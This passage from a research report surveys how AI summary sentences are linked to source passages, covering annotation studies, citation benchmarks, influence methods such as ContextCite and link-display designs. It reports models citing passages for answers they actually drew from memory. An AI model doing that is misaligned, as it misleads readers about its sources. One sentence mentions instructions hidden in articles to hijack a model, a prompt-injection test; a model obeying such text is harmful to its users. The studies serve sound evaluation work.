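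Annotators also marked whether a linked passage refuted the summary sentence. With one linked sentence, they marked a refutation in 10% of judgments on the embedding links and in none on the entailment model's links. With three linked sentences, the rates were 10% and 7%. The higher rates for embedding links fit the weakness of cosine similarity, which gives high scores to text on the same topic whether or not the facts agree.

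The second experiment compared two kinds of summary written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model several generations old. The model wrote the "abstractive" summaries directly from the source text. For the "hybrid" summaries, a program called occams extracted important sentences, and the model rewrote them as a readable paragraph under instructions not to add anything. The two kinds were about equally close to human summaries in content. Annotators then judged the three best embedding matches for 30 sentences from each kind of summary in each dataset. Two groups of three annotators judged the cyber summaries, one with general knowledge and one with expertise in cyber security.

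The hybrid summaries got full support more often on all three datasets. At least 74% of the judgments on hybrid sentences from TAC and the cyber reports were "full support", against 58.9% for CrisisFACTS, whose snippets were often broken off or garbled. Refutations were rarer, and for the most part followed the same pattern:

| Dataset | Refuted, hybrid | Refuted, abstractive | Conflicting facts | Missing or garbled content | Related topic or other |
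|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAC 2011 | 5.6% | 13.3% | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Cyber, analysts | 7.8% | 14.4% | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Cyber, experts | 8.9% | 10.0% | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| CrisisFACTS | 8.9% | 8.9% | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The last three columns count types of error across both kinds of summary, after the researchers removed duplicates. With 90 judgments per condition, there were 12 refutations versus five for TAC, and nine versus eight for the cyber experts.

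Most of these refutations came from faulty links. In the news and disaster texts, the conflicts were mainly "time shifts", where the linked passage described an earlier or later moment when the facts were different. Linking sentence B to source sentence 5, which gives a superseded theory of a software flaw, would be this kind of mistake. In the cyber reports, the second and third matches often concerned a related but different subject. The guidelines allowed annotators to count such near misses as refutations, even when another of the three passages fully supported the sentence. One example in the guidelines paired a summary sentence about 17 men arrested for poaching turtles with a passage about a different group of 13.

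The study found some errors in the summaries themselves. In one source, a widow had been married to an alleged gunman for almost ten years, but in the hybrid summary she had known him for almost ten years. An abstractive summary described one of four alleged masterminds of a terrorist attack as "the" mastermind.

Sentence B was based on a hybrid summary of a cyber report. In the source, it was "likely" that a network had been compromised. GPT-3.5 changed this to "highly likely", despite the instruction to keep to the facts. (The study's appendix gives the new wording as "very likely".) The best match was the correct source sentence, so a close reader could have compared the two. Only two of the six annotators marked a refutation. Of those two, one rated the sentence as partially supported and the other, a cyber expert, rated it as fully supported.

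Annotators disagreed in this way throughout the study. Among the general analysts who judged the cyber summaries, one marked 16 refutations, another three and the third none. The experts marked one, two and 14. The two groups had only seven refuted sentences in common. In four of the six rounds of annotation, one of the three annotators marked no refutations. The software preset the answer to "no", so some of these annotators may have skipped the question. With so few annotators, the refutation rates depend heavily on who happened to be strict.

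The experts also rated links "full support" more often than the general analysts did. They may have filled gaps between passage and summary from their own knowledge. If so, the same links would be inadequate for an official who reads the report without that knowledge.

### Are paraphrased extracts easier to link?

The researchers concluded that a paraphrased extract is easier to link to its source than a summary written from the full text. But the comparison was uneven because, for hybrid summaries, the linking program searched only the extract. A TAC extract was about 100 words, typically five sentences, and annotators saw three of those sentences.

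If a summary sentence rewords one of five extract sentences, three sentences picked at random will include the right one 60% of the time. If it merges two, a random three will include both 30% of the time. For an abstractive summary, the program had to search ten news articles. If these had 200 sentences in total, a random three would include the right one 1.5% of the time. The hybrid links were therefore much more likely to be right by chance, regardless of how the summaries were worded.

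The model that writes a hybrid summary sees only the extract, so a developer might reasonably answer that the design is meant to benefit from a narrower search and that there is no reason to look elsewhere. On that view, the experiment shows that a system with an extraction step produces better links. It leaves open whether paraphrased text is itself easier to trace. Testing that would require searching the full source for both kinds of summary.

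The restriction also limits what readers can reach through the links. If occams had extracted only the first three sentences of the incident report, no link could have led to the earlier theory about a software flaw or to a correction printed later in the same document.

Some independent evidence supports the idea that copying helps. *Where did you get that?* quotes a 2024 paper by Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, who compared systems ranging from search engines, which quote sources, to language models, which rewrite freely. As systems rewrote more freely, the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as 50% and people took up to three times as long to verify the information.

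### Citation benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Benchmarks usually score citations by precision and recall. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) defines precision as the share of citations that support their claims, and recall as the share of claims that are fully supported. Suppose a summary makes three claims with one citation each. One citation fully supports its claim and the other two give no support, so precision and recall are both 1/3. Removing one of the unsupportive citations raises precision to 1/2 but leaves recall at 1/3. Developers can therefore improve precision just by showing fewer citations. Many benchmarks also report F1, which combines the two scores as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is 0.4 after the removal.

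On the benchmark that accompanied ALCE in 2023, the best systems gave complete supporting citations for only about 50% of answers, according to *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026).

More recent figures come from TREC, an annual series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2025 it had two relevant competitions, or "tracks". In the RAG track, systems answer complex requests from a large collection of web documents, and *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) stresses that the answers must be traceable to evidence. In the RAGTIME track, systems write reports from news in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Thirteen teams and the organisers submitted 125 runs to it, according to *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026).

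*Team IDACCS at TREC 2025*, by Conroy, Green and colleagues, describes an updated hybrid system that some of the researchers behind *Where did you get that?* entered in both tracks. The tool occams made an extract twice the length of the intended report, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 condensed it, and a smaller embedding model from the Sentence-T5 family added the links. In the RAG track, the system achieved about 75% on both precision and recall, among the best entries, but roughly one citation in four did not support its sentence. Another team in that track had a weighted precision and recall of 0.472, according to NIST's *Proceedings*. Its score rose only to 0.481 when the organisers supplied the documents, which suggests that finding documents was not its main difficulty.

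The same hybrid system ranked near the bottom for citations in the RAGTIME track, and Conroy and colleagues could not explain why. Their linking code had come near the top in a 2024 pilot, and two of their three entries in a practice round that summer had beaten the average. One of the low-scoring entries consisted of extracted sentences, which should be trivial to link because a copied sentence supports itself. Its poor score could just as easily be due to a fault in the scoring, or in how the entry was put together, as to weak links. Until someone explains the result, the two tracks neither confirm nor refute the claim that paraphrased extracts are easier to link.

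The extraction step also affected what the reports contained. In the RAG track, the hybrid system covered less of the required content than the leading entries, some of which used AI agents that search and write in several rounds. The hybrid system cost about one cent per summary, while a partner team's agent system cost an estimated 50 cents. For the longest RAGTIME reports, hybrid entries took the top two places on content, which the team attributes to better control of length.

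*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) finds that newer models that write citations into the text as they go still struggle to locate the exact passage within a document. Matching each citation to the closest real passage afterwards improved results substantially. The most practical arrangement may therefore be for the model to propose a citation and a matching program to correct its position. Even with that correction, the link for sentence B would lead to a sentence that doesn't fully support it.

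All of these scores depend on who or what decides that a passage supports a claim. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, describes entailment models as a standard judge, but their judgments can differ sharply from people's. Slobodkin and colleagues' entailment model rated only 49.8% of ALCE's answer sentences as supported, while human judges rated 87.6% as supported. The cited documents were long, and over a quarter of the sentences had no citation, both of which may have contributed to the gap. Slobodkin and colleagues also found that an older model, TRUE, agreed with people better than TrueTeacher, the judge used in *Cite Pretrain*.

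Language models now do much of this judging. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* has GPT-5.4 and human evaluators score the same citations on a five-point scale for support and relevance, which shows where they disagree. Conroy and colleagues had one automatic judge score the same submission twice and got somewhat different results, although citation scores changed less than content scores. When they wrote, both TREC tracks had released only automatic scores for citations, and the team was waiting for human judgments to explain its RAGTIME result.

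## Testing whether the linked passage influenced the sentence

A matching program creates links by comparing a finished summary with its source. It would produce the same links if someone had written the summary without opening the source, so the links can show that a passage supports a sentence, but not whether the model used that passage to write it.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the model received the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on it. Most evaluations check only support, which Wallat and colleagues call correctness.

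A model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite a passage that confirms it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The citation is correct, and the answer looks the same as one taken from the passage. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to change the passage and see whether the sentence changes too.

### Removing one passage at a time

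A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of a sentence's tokens gives the probability of the whole sentence. The simplest intervention test, leave-one-out, uses this number in three steps:

1. Record the probability of the original summary sentence when the model has the whole source.
2. Delete one passage and record the probability of the same sentence again, keeping the earlier part of the summary in place.
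3. Score the passage by the fall in the logarithm of the probability.

For a summary sentence R, a source C, a request Q and a passage sᵢ,

score(sᵢ) = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without sᵢ, Q)

Sentence B from the invented incident report is "Attackers highly likely entered through a stolen password". If deleting source sentence 1 cut sentence B's probability from 50% to 2%, source sentence 1 would score ln(0.50/0.02), or 3.2. If deleting the sentence about the outage cut the probability only to 49%, the outage sentence would score 0.02.

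Testing each passage requires a separate run of the model, which is slow for long sources. In one of the datasets Cohen-Wang and colleagues used, articles average 166 sentences and the longest has 872.

### ContextCite's random removals

ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, deletes many sentences at once. In each run, every source sentence has an even chance of staying or going, and the program records the probability of the original summary sentence. It converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because probabilities stop at 0 and 1 but the predictions of a linear model do not. It then fits the model

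log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where vᵢ is 1 if source sentence i stayed and 0 if it went. The weight wᵢ is that sentence's score.

Here are four runs for sentence B with made-up probabilities, using only source sentences 1 (the stolen password), 2 (the three servers) and 5 (the software flaw):

| Source sentences kept | Probability of sentence B | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 5 | 50% | 0.00 |
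| 1 only | 40% | −0.41 |
| 2 only | 1% | −4.60 |
| 5 only | 2% | −3.89 |

Each source sentence is present in two runs and absent from two, so its weight is the average log-odds with it minus the average without it. For source sentence 1, that is −0.2 − (−4.2), or about 4.0. Source sentence 5 gets about 0.6 and source sentence 2 about −0.1. The fitting procedure also penalises large weights, which reduces negligible ones to exactly zero. A penalty that took 0.2 off the size of each weight would leave 3.8 for source sentence 1, 0.4 for source sentence 5 and zero for source sentence 2.

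The scores can also be used to predict the effect of removing source sentences. Before the penalty, these weights imply that sentence B would have a probability of about 54% if only source sentence 2 were missing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting aside a few removals to test such predictions. If the measured probability were 10%, the scores would deserve little trust.

The penalty suits the problem because a summary sentence usually depends on only a few source sentences. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of those sentences, but only logarithmically with the length of the source. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a source of 98 sentences. The same runs can be reused for every sentence in the summary, but 32 runs still take about 32 times as much computation as writing the summary.

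Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on news summaries and two question-answering datasets with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They measured how far a sentence's probability fell when they deleted the highest-scoring source sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, including the embedding similarity that many matching programs use. But both measures equate influence with the effect of deletion, so they can't reveal cases where deletion is a misleading test of influence.

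### Faster methods from 2025 and 2026

The model's attention weights are a source of evidence that takes less computation to use. They govern how much the model draws on each earlier token as it writes the next, and each of its many attention "heads" has its own weights. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents AT2, which learns from random removals how much to rely on each head. Training takes the equivalent of about 64,000 runs per model, as many as ContextCite would use for 2,000 summaries at 32 runs each. After that, scoring a new sentence takes less than half the time of a single run. On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 performed about as well as fitting a new linear model to many removals for each example.

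*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates all the leave-one-out scores together. Its algorithm partially weakens tokens instead of deleting them, and calculates how the output responds to random combinations of these changes. For a tolerated error ε, the number of model calls grows in proportion to √(log(1/ε))/ε, regardless of the source's length. This guarantee requires the model to be "stable", which roughly means that complex interactions among tokens have little effect on the output. The experiments used Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model.

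*SelfCite* (2025) trains models to cite by rewarding them based on the results of removal tests. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) replaces the extra forward runs with a single backward calculation, but it scores components of a model's computation, which are not necessarily source passages.

### Do models cite sources for answers they already held?

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a model that its developer, Cohere, trained to answer from documents and cite them. The model answered real search queries using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers took a short phrase that had received a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document and asked the question again. They reasoned that, because the bare phrase is not evidence for anything, a model that cited the altered document for it was probably matching words to an answer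 it already had.

The model repeated the original phrase in 63–70% of the new answers. It cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the phrase was added to a random document, 57% when it was added to a relevant document that the model had not cited before, and 55% when it was added to a document that the model had cited for something else.

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations, but the figure measures how often the model cited a document after the answer was planted in it, not how many ordinary citations are post-rationalised. The low rate for random documents also suggests that the model was not matching words alone. A relevant document with the answer pasted at the end might reasonably look like evidence. The researchers acknowledge that the test assumes the added text does not change how the model arrives at its answer. They tested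 only one model.

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) used a more direct test. The researchers changed a number in the passages, such as the year of an Olympic Games from 2016 to 2029, and asked the question again. A model that answered 2029 had used the passages, while one that answered 2016 had relied on memory. Across six open models, the share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The share generally rose with size within the Qwen2.5 family, reaching 13.3% for the 14-billion-parameter model. The four largest models attached citations to 89–100% of their answers from memory, about as often as to their other answers.

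These rates depend on how far the replacement is from the truth. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. The test therefore measures how often the model answers from memory when its memory conflicts with the passages. When the two agree, either could have produced the answer.

Abbas and colleagues also found that entailment models were no better than chance at identifying which answers came from memory. They explain this by saying that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That may be true in ordinary use, but it cannot explain this result, because the researchers had removed the remembered number from every passage. The cited passages therefore did not support those answers, and a good support check should have caught them. The result is better evidence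 that entailment models overlook changed numbers.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) examines how a model's internal calculations produce citations. According to Abbas and colleagues, it found that one model with 8 billion parameters used simple rules of thumb to generate citations in parallel with the answer.

### ProvenAI and the gap between cited and influential sources

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) combines a citation check with a removal test. The system used the small model Qwen2.5-3B to answer 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from more than one document. It answered 53.53% correctly and had a mean citation fidelity of 71.55%. Citation fidelity is an F1 score comparing the titles of the cited documents with the titles the benchmark lists as evidence. It does not establish that a passage supports the answer or that the model used it.

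Faizan and Alharthi switched off the removal test for the full set because it would have needed about 11 runs per question. Their evidence on influence is a single worked example, which asks whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly identified both as American and cited the two right documents. The program then removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn and had the model answer again. It scored each document as

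influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in the citations

where both changes run from 0 to 1. One of the two cited documents fell below the threshold for influence, while seven of the eight uncited documents reached it. Faizan and Alharthi suggest that passages about other American film-makers reinforced the answer.

The scores make the example less striking. They averaged 0.97 out of 1, so the lowest of the ten was at least about 0.65. Removing the cited document with "weak" influence therefore changed the output considerably, but less than removing the others did. The program set the threshold at the median score unless the median fell below a fixed minimum. The model could cite at most two documents, so at least six of the eight that reached the threshold had to go uncited.

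Removing almost any document changed nearly the whole output, which may mean that the small model's wording was unstable. Harmless rewording raises this score. ContextCite avoids this problem by measuring the probability of the original sentence. The score can also miss real influence. If removing a document cuts the probability of the model's preferred word from 90% to 60%, the model may still write the same word. The example shows that an output can pass a citation check perfectly without the check establishing which documents the output depended on, but one question is not enough to establish how common this is.

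### What removal tests miss

Repeated passages can hide each other's influence, as when the incident report gives the number of servers twice. Suppose sentence A, "Three servers were affected", has a probability of 90% if either passage remains and 5% if both are removed. Leave-one-out gives both passages a score of zero, and a faster estimate of the same scores has the same problem. ContextCite removes passages at random and sometimes removes both, so in this example it gives each a weight of about 2.6.

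Even so, the linear model wrongly predicts that removing one copy would lower the probability from 97% to 71%, when it would actually stay at 90%. More copies make the problem worse. With five copies, random removal drops all of them in only one run out of 32 on average, and ContextCite may have only 32 runs in total.

Deleting a passage may not change an answer that the model has also memorized. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected ContextCite to reveal answers from memory by attributing them to no passage. Abbas and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, measuring how often a method ranks a random answer from memory above a random answer from the passages. Guessing would score 0.5, and ContextCite scored 0.507 with 64 removals. Abbas and colleagues' best method compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79 across the six models. They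 consider even this too inaccurate to act on, because it mainly detects what a model knows. Qwen2.5-7B could give 220 of the original answers without any passages, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases.

Deleting text can also leave an input that no one would write. Without source sentence 2, the incident report goes straight from the stolen password to "Two of the servers held payroll records", although it has not mentioned any servers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that a pronoun may refer to a different person once the sentence before it is deleted. AT2 and the version of ContextCite in *Tokengeist* (2026) instead leave the text in place and stop the model from attending to it. This keeps the positions of the remaining words fixed, but the model still processes a text with gaps.

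Replacing facts avoids the gaps but creates other problems. Qwen2.5-14B's answers disputed the false numbers in about a quarter of cases. In an earlier round, Abbas and colleagues forgot to change the passages' titles, so some models could still read the true number there. That mistake roughly doubled the measured rates of answering from memory.

A source passage can also influence a sentence indirectly, through an earlier sentence in the summary. If a summary says that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, the model may have derived the second statement from the first. ContextCite keeps the first statement in place while it tests the second, so it may find no source for the man's age.

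Researchers have long disagreed about attention weights as an alternative. As Cohen-Wang and colleagues recount in the AT2 paper, Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that attention correlated poorly with other measures of importance, and that they could often change it without much effect on the output. Serrano and Smith found the same year that attention did predict some effects, though less well than gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. In the ContextCite tests, average attention did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. AT2's results suggest that some attention heads carry useful evidence if researchers first use removals to identify them. A display that simply highlights the words with the most attention lacks this check.

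Most of these methods need token probabilities or a model's internal workings, which the companies behind the strongest models generally don't provide. The experiments therefore used open models, mostly small ones, and their results may not apply to the strongest current models.

### Does a reader checking a fact need to know about influence?

For a single claim, it is usually enough that the linked passage supports it, even if the passage did not influence the sentence. People often cite sources this way. A doctor who has known a dosage for years may look up a reference before writing it down, and that reference supports the dosage as well as it would if the doctor had learned it there.

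Links based on influence could even make checking harder. If the model had learned a fact in training, a display that showed only influential passages could leave a well-supported sentence without a link. Faizan and Alharthi add that readers may mistake a detailed record of influence for proof that the answer is correct.

Abbas and colleagues argue the opposite, that a passage which agrees with a claim but did not produce it lacks "confirmatory power". This goes too far, since a reliable report that three servers were affected is evidence for that number whether or not the model read it. Wallat and colleagues argue more convincingly that, in law and medicine, the documents may be too complex for readers to easily judge whether they support a claim, and a citation that misrepresents how the model reached its answer encourages misplaced trust.

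Much of the disagreement depends on how many links the reader checks. A reader who checks every claim against its passage can ignore influence, but one who checks three links out of ten and trusts the rest is assuming that the model worked from the source throughout. If the model wrote the three checked sentences from its training, their accuracy is weak evidence that it correctly reported an obscure detail it could only have learned from the source.

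ODNI's Directive 206 requires an endnote when an analyst's judgment depends on a source. The rule concerns the analyst's reasoning, not the model's. If an analyst reads a passage and accepts a claim because of it, the judgment depends on that passage, regardless of what the model used to generate the claim.

Influence matters much more to someone investigating why a summary went wrong. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York. ContextCite traced the refusal to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. A search for supporting passages would have had nothing to match, because a refusal makes no claim about the article. The researchers also hid instructions in articles to hijack the model's response, and ContextCite ranked the hidden text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. For a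 summary of many documents, influence scores could show that one article shaped most of the text even though the links are spread evenly across all of them.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also propose using influence to check facts, by finding the passages that influenced a statement and then checking whether they support it. In their test, Llama-3-8B judged its own answers more accurately when given only the most influential passages than when given the whole source. They did not compare these with passages chosen by similarity, so the benefit may have come simply from giving the model less text.

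## Showing links and colour-coding the type of match

Once a program has found the passage behind a summary sentence, a designer has to decide how to show it. The usual choice is a numbered citation. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang et al., 2025) calls such citations "low-scent", a term from research on how people look for information. The number gives hardly any hint of the evidence behind it, so readers have to open the source to find out whether it is useful.

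### What each kind of link costs the reader

| Design | What the reader gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered citation | A compact pointer that also works in print | The reader must follow it to learn anything about the evidence |
| Hover highlight | A quick look at the match, with no marks on the page until then | The match disappears when the pointer moves, and the passage must already be on screen |
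| Click-to-scroll | The passage itself, wherever it is in the source | The reader loses their place in the source |
| Connecting line | A visible path from sentence to passage | Several lines at once cross each other and the text |
| Side-by-side panes | Both wordings in view for comparison | Each text gets about half the screen |

Most displays combine several of these methods. SumSifter used clickable numbers, two panes and a connecting line, while Traceable Text showed its phrase links on hover. *SUMMVIS* (Vig, Kryściński and colleagues, 2021) also put a miniature view of the source's markings in the scroll bar, so readers could see where the matches fell in a long document.

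Kambhamettu and colleagues gave 15 people an AI-generated answer with plain citations, along with a chatbot loaded with the cited papers. Most people ignored the citations and went straight to the chatbot. One of them took 47 seconds to read a chatbot reply, open the paper behind it and ask a question to make sense of the passage.

### How much text a link should cover

The size of the linked units matters as much as the way the reader reaches them. Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025), in *LAQuer*, estimated how much source text a reader would have to get through, using news summaries whose supporting passages people had marked by hand. The figures are average numbers of characters:

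| Source text shown | To check one claim | To check a whole summary sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases | 128 | 231 |
| Sentences | 279 | 485 |
| Documents | 4,680 | 7,227 |

Linking to sentences instead of documents cuts the reading by more than 90%, and linking to phrases roughly halves what is left. Hirsch and colleagues report that linking single claims to phrases cuts the reading by 54% compared with linking whole summary sentences to phrases. However, they calculated this from the wrong baseline, the 279 characters for claims linked to source sentences. The correct baseline in their data is 231 characters, which makes the reduction 45%.

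Short links can also leave out words the reader needs. If the link from sentence B of the incident report's summary highlighted only "entered the network through a stolen password", it would omit "likely", and the reader could miss that the summary had changed this to "highly likely". Highlighting the phrase strongly and the rest of its sentence faintly would avoid this with little downside.

### Letting the reader choose the words

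Most displays fix their links in advance, but nobody can predict which detail a reader will doubt. LAQuer ("localized attribution queries") lets the reader select any stretch of the generated text, even a single word, and ask for its source.

A language model first rewrites the selection so that it makes sense on its own. In an answer about labelling genetically modified food, "They deserve to know what they are eating" becomes a statement about consumers. The system then looks for source phrases that support the rewritten statement. In one version, it prompts a language model to copy out the phrases, and a program checks that they occur in the source. If they don't, the program looks for a near match and then repeats the request up to five times. If that fails, it uses the links the text already had or, if there were none, all the source documents. The other version uses cosine similarity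 to compare the model's internal representations of the words in the two texts.

Hirsch and colleagues tested the method without readers. They used GPT-4o to split the generated texts into simple facts, about 2.6 per sentence, and a program to mark the words that expressed each fact, as a reader might. The table gives results for the prompted version on texts written without citations. The researchers used an entailment model to check whether the linked text supported each rewritten fact, and judged a sample of 20 examples per row themselves.

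| Task and linked text | Supported, entailment model | Supported, human judges | Words to read, excluding common ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, all source documents | 84.5% | 91.5% | 1,682 |
| Summaries, LAQuer phrases | 49.7% | 39.0% | 32 |
| Answers, all source documents | 71.0% | 90.9% | 4,637 |
| Answers, LAQuer phrases | 65.4% | 59.5% | 38 |

The method greatly reduces the amount of reading, but for summaries the short passages supported the fact less than half the time. Passages found by comparing internal representations did much worse, supporting 13% of the facts in summaries and 18% in answers.

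Many of the failures involve background information. For a summary about the judge Brett Kavanaugh, the system found the passage about issues in his confirmation hearings but no passage showing that the hearings were for the Supreme Court. A reader who already knew that might find the link good enough. When the facts kept their original wording, which assumes such background, the entailment model rated 62.5% of those in summaries as supported.

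Someone who selected "highly likely" in sentence B would probably reach source sentence 1 and notice the difference. But LAQuer helps only readers who already have a doubt, as would the on-request links that one of SumSifter's testers suggested.

### Unfolding the evidence in steps

Attribution Gradients, Kambhamettu and colleagues' display, gives the reader a little more evidence with each click. The prototype works on answers to scientific questions, with GPT-5.1 analysing the cited papers:

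1. The reader clicks on a sentence and sees the separate claims in it.
2. Selecting a claim brings up bars that count the excerpts for and against it.
3. Opening a bar shows the excerpts themselves.
4. A button opens the paper beside the answer, scrolled to the highlighted excerpt, with a generated note on how it relates to the claim.
5. If the excerpt relies on another paper, the reader can expand it to see excerpts from that paper.

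An excerpt is black if the paper supports the claim with its own evidence, and grey if it cites other work in support. For contradiction, the corresponding colours are red and pink. The excerpts come from every paper cited in the answer, including those that the sentence itself doesn't cite. In the incident report example, source sentence 5, "An earlier report had blamed a software flaw", could therefore appear beside the password claim. It would probably be pink, since the conclusion comes from another report.

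The 15 people who had tried the chatbot, all students experienced in reading research papers, also used Attribution Gradients. They had ten minutes with each interface to review the evidence for one claim, then rewrote the claim from memory. A doctoral student who didn't know which interface they had used gave the rewritten claims an average grade of 4.00 after Attribution Gradients and 2.87 after the chatbot. The average scores for factual correctness were 4.13 and 3.07, respectively. Eight participants wrote a revision that included evidence on both sides, six of them after using Attribution Gradients.

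Participants also recognised more of the evidence afterwards, answering 51% of the questions about it correctly, compared with 17% after using the chatbot. That comparison favours the new display because the researchers drew the questions from its list of excerpts. The study tested the design as a whole, so it can't show how much the colours contributed, and it didn't measure whether people caught false statements. The prototype was too slow for everyday use, and the researchers found some of the papers by hand.

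### Three things a colour can mean

The colour of a link can show how the summary reused the source, how high a program scores the match between the two texts, or whether the source supports the claim. The incident report's summary looks different under each scheme. The match strengths below are the word-overlap scores calculated earlier.

| Summary sentence | Reuse | Match strength | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
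| A. Three servers were affected. | Blue: copied | Dark green: 1.00 | Green: supported |
| B. Attackers highly likely entered through a stolen password. | Purple: paraphrased | Dark green: 0.88 | Orange: not fully supported |
| C. The attackers demanded a ransom. | Grey: no match | Pale green: 0.60 | Grey: no support |

Sentence B looks safe when the colour shows reuse, because summaries normally paraphrase. It looks almost as good as sentence A when the colour shows match strength. The reader has a reason to check it only when the colour shows support.

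Even those colours work only if the designer has included one for overstated claims. Attribution Gradients and the Summary Verification Space both sort excerpts into support and contradiction. In their instructions to GPT-5.1, Kambhamettu and colleagues define support as evidence that "clearly supports or aligns with the statement". Source sentence 1 aligns with sentence B, so it might well appear in black. ODNI's analysts would need a stricter definition, because they use "likely" and "very likely" for different ranges of probability.

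### SummVis, where readers infer the match type

SummVis, an early display of this kind, came from Salesforce Research and Stanford University in 2021. Vig and colleagues built it for researchers who wanted to see what summarisation models were doing wrong. It marks individual words:

- A solid underline marks a run of words that also occurs in the source.
- A dotted underline marks a word whose embedding is close to that of some source word, above a threshold that the user sets.
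- Bold type marks a word that does not occur in the source, and bold red marks a new name or other entity.
- Grey type marks very common words, which the matching ignores.

Hovering over a word shows its closest matches in the source with a similarity score, and clicking the word scrolls the source to the best match. The colour of a solid underline shows which summary sentence the words belong to, not the type of match, so the reader can find the corresponding words in the source.

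The reader works out the type of match by combining shared wording with similar meaning:

| | Similar meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Shared wording | Extraction: the summary copies the source | Misinterpretation: the summary reuses the words in another sense |
| New wording | Abstraction: the summary paraphrases | Hallucination: the content is absent from the source |

Long solid underlines suggest copied text, and dotted underlines suggest paraphrase. Bold words with no dotted underline may be hallucinations. Sentence A would have a solid underline, and sentence C would have "demanded" and "ransom" in bold. In sentence B, only "highly", the problem word, would be bold. Marking single words can therefore expose a change that one colour for the whole sentence would hide. But an accurate paraphrase, such as "passcode" for "password", would also be bold, so the reader still has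 to judge each new word.

The colour-coding has no category for misinterpretation, so a copied phrase with its meaning reversed can look like plain extraction. For example, a summary might change "Staff reported no outage" to "Staff reported an outage". If the program ignored "no" and "an" as common words, nothing in the false version would stand out.

Similarity scores can also mislead. Vig and colleagues looked at a news article whose author's name was missing. Three of four models, all versions of BART or PEGASUS from around 2020, invented names for people. When the researchers compared the summaries with one written by a person, the correct word "man" scored at most 0.21 for similarity, while the invented "David" scored 0.28. Both were closest to "Timothy", a name in the human summary. A display that used darker colours for higher scores would have made the invented name look better supported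 than the correct word. Vig and colleagues acknowledge that these scores may be unreliable and offer the hover feature so that users can check the match. Their paper demonstrates the tool on examples and reports no test with users.

### TROVE, where a model names the match type

Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TROVE*, tested whether language models can find the source sentences behind a text and name the match type themselves. They use four labels:

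- Quotation: a full or partial copy of the source sentence.
- Compression: a paraphrase or a summary of one or more source sentences.
- Inference: something that follows logically from the source, including a generalisation or a more specific version.
- Others: anything else, including contradiction and negation.

Each label belongs to a link, so one summary sentence can have several labels. In an example about womb transplants in Sweden, a single summary sentence quotes two source sentences and compresses three others.

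To build the dataset, Zhu and colleagues took English and Chinese texts from existing collections of summaries and question-answering tasks. For each sentence, three search methods each proposed ten source sentences, and the researchers kept those that at least two methods had found. GPT-4o then selected the relevant ones and labelled them. Eight graduate students corrected its work and searched the documents for anything it had missed, such as, in one case, the sentence giving the size of a library's collection. The students spent about 510 hours on 5,199 sentences.

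The researchers gave 10% of the examples to more than one student annotator and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Depending on the language and the number of documents, kappa was 0.60–0.74 for choosing source sentences but only 0.49–0.62 for labelling them. The students all started from GPT-4o's suggestions, which probably made them agree more than they would have independently. Even so, they often disagreed about whether a match was paraphrase or inference, a distinction that would look clear-cut in a coloured display.

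The 11 models in the test date from 2024 or earlier. They did better when a search program first picked out likely source sentences. With that help, Gemini 1.5 Pro had an F1 score of 65% for finding the right source sentences, and GPT-4o had 63%. When the label had to be right as well, their scores dropped to 39% and 37%. GPT-4o's labels compare with the human ones as follows:

| Human label | GPT-4o: quotation | GPT-4o: compression | GPT-4o: inference | GPT-4o: others | Labelled correctly |
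|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | 1,042 | 533 | 110 | 5 | 62% |
| Compression | 423 | 1,600 | 562 | 12 | 62% |
| Inference | 56 | 311 | 299 | 6 | 44% |
| Others | 3 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 25% |

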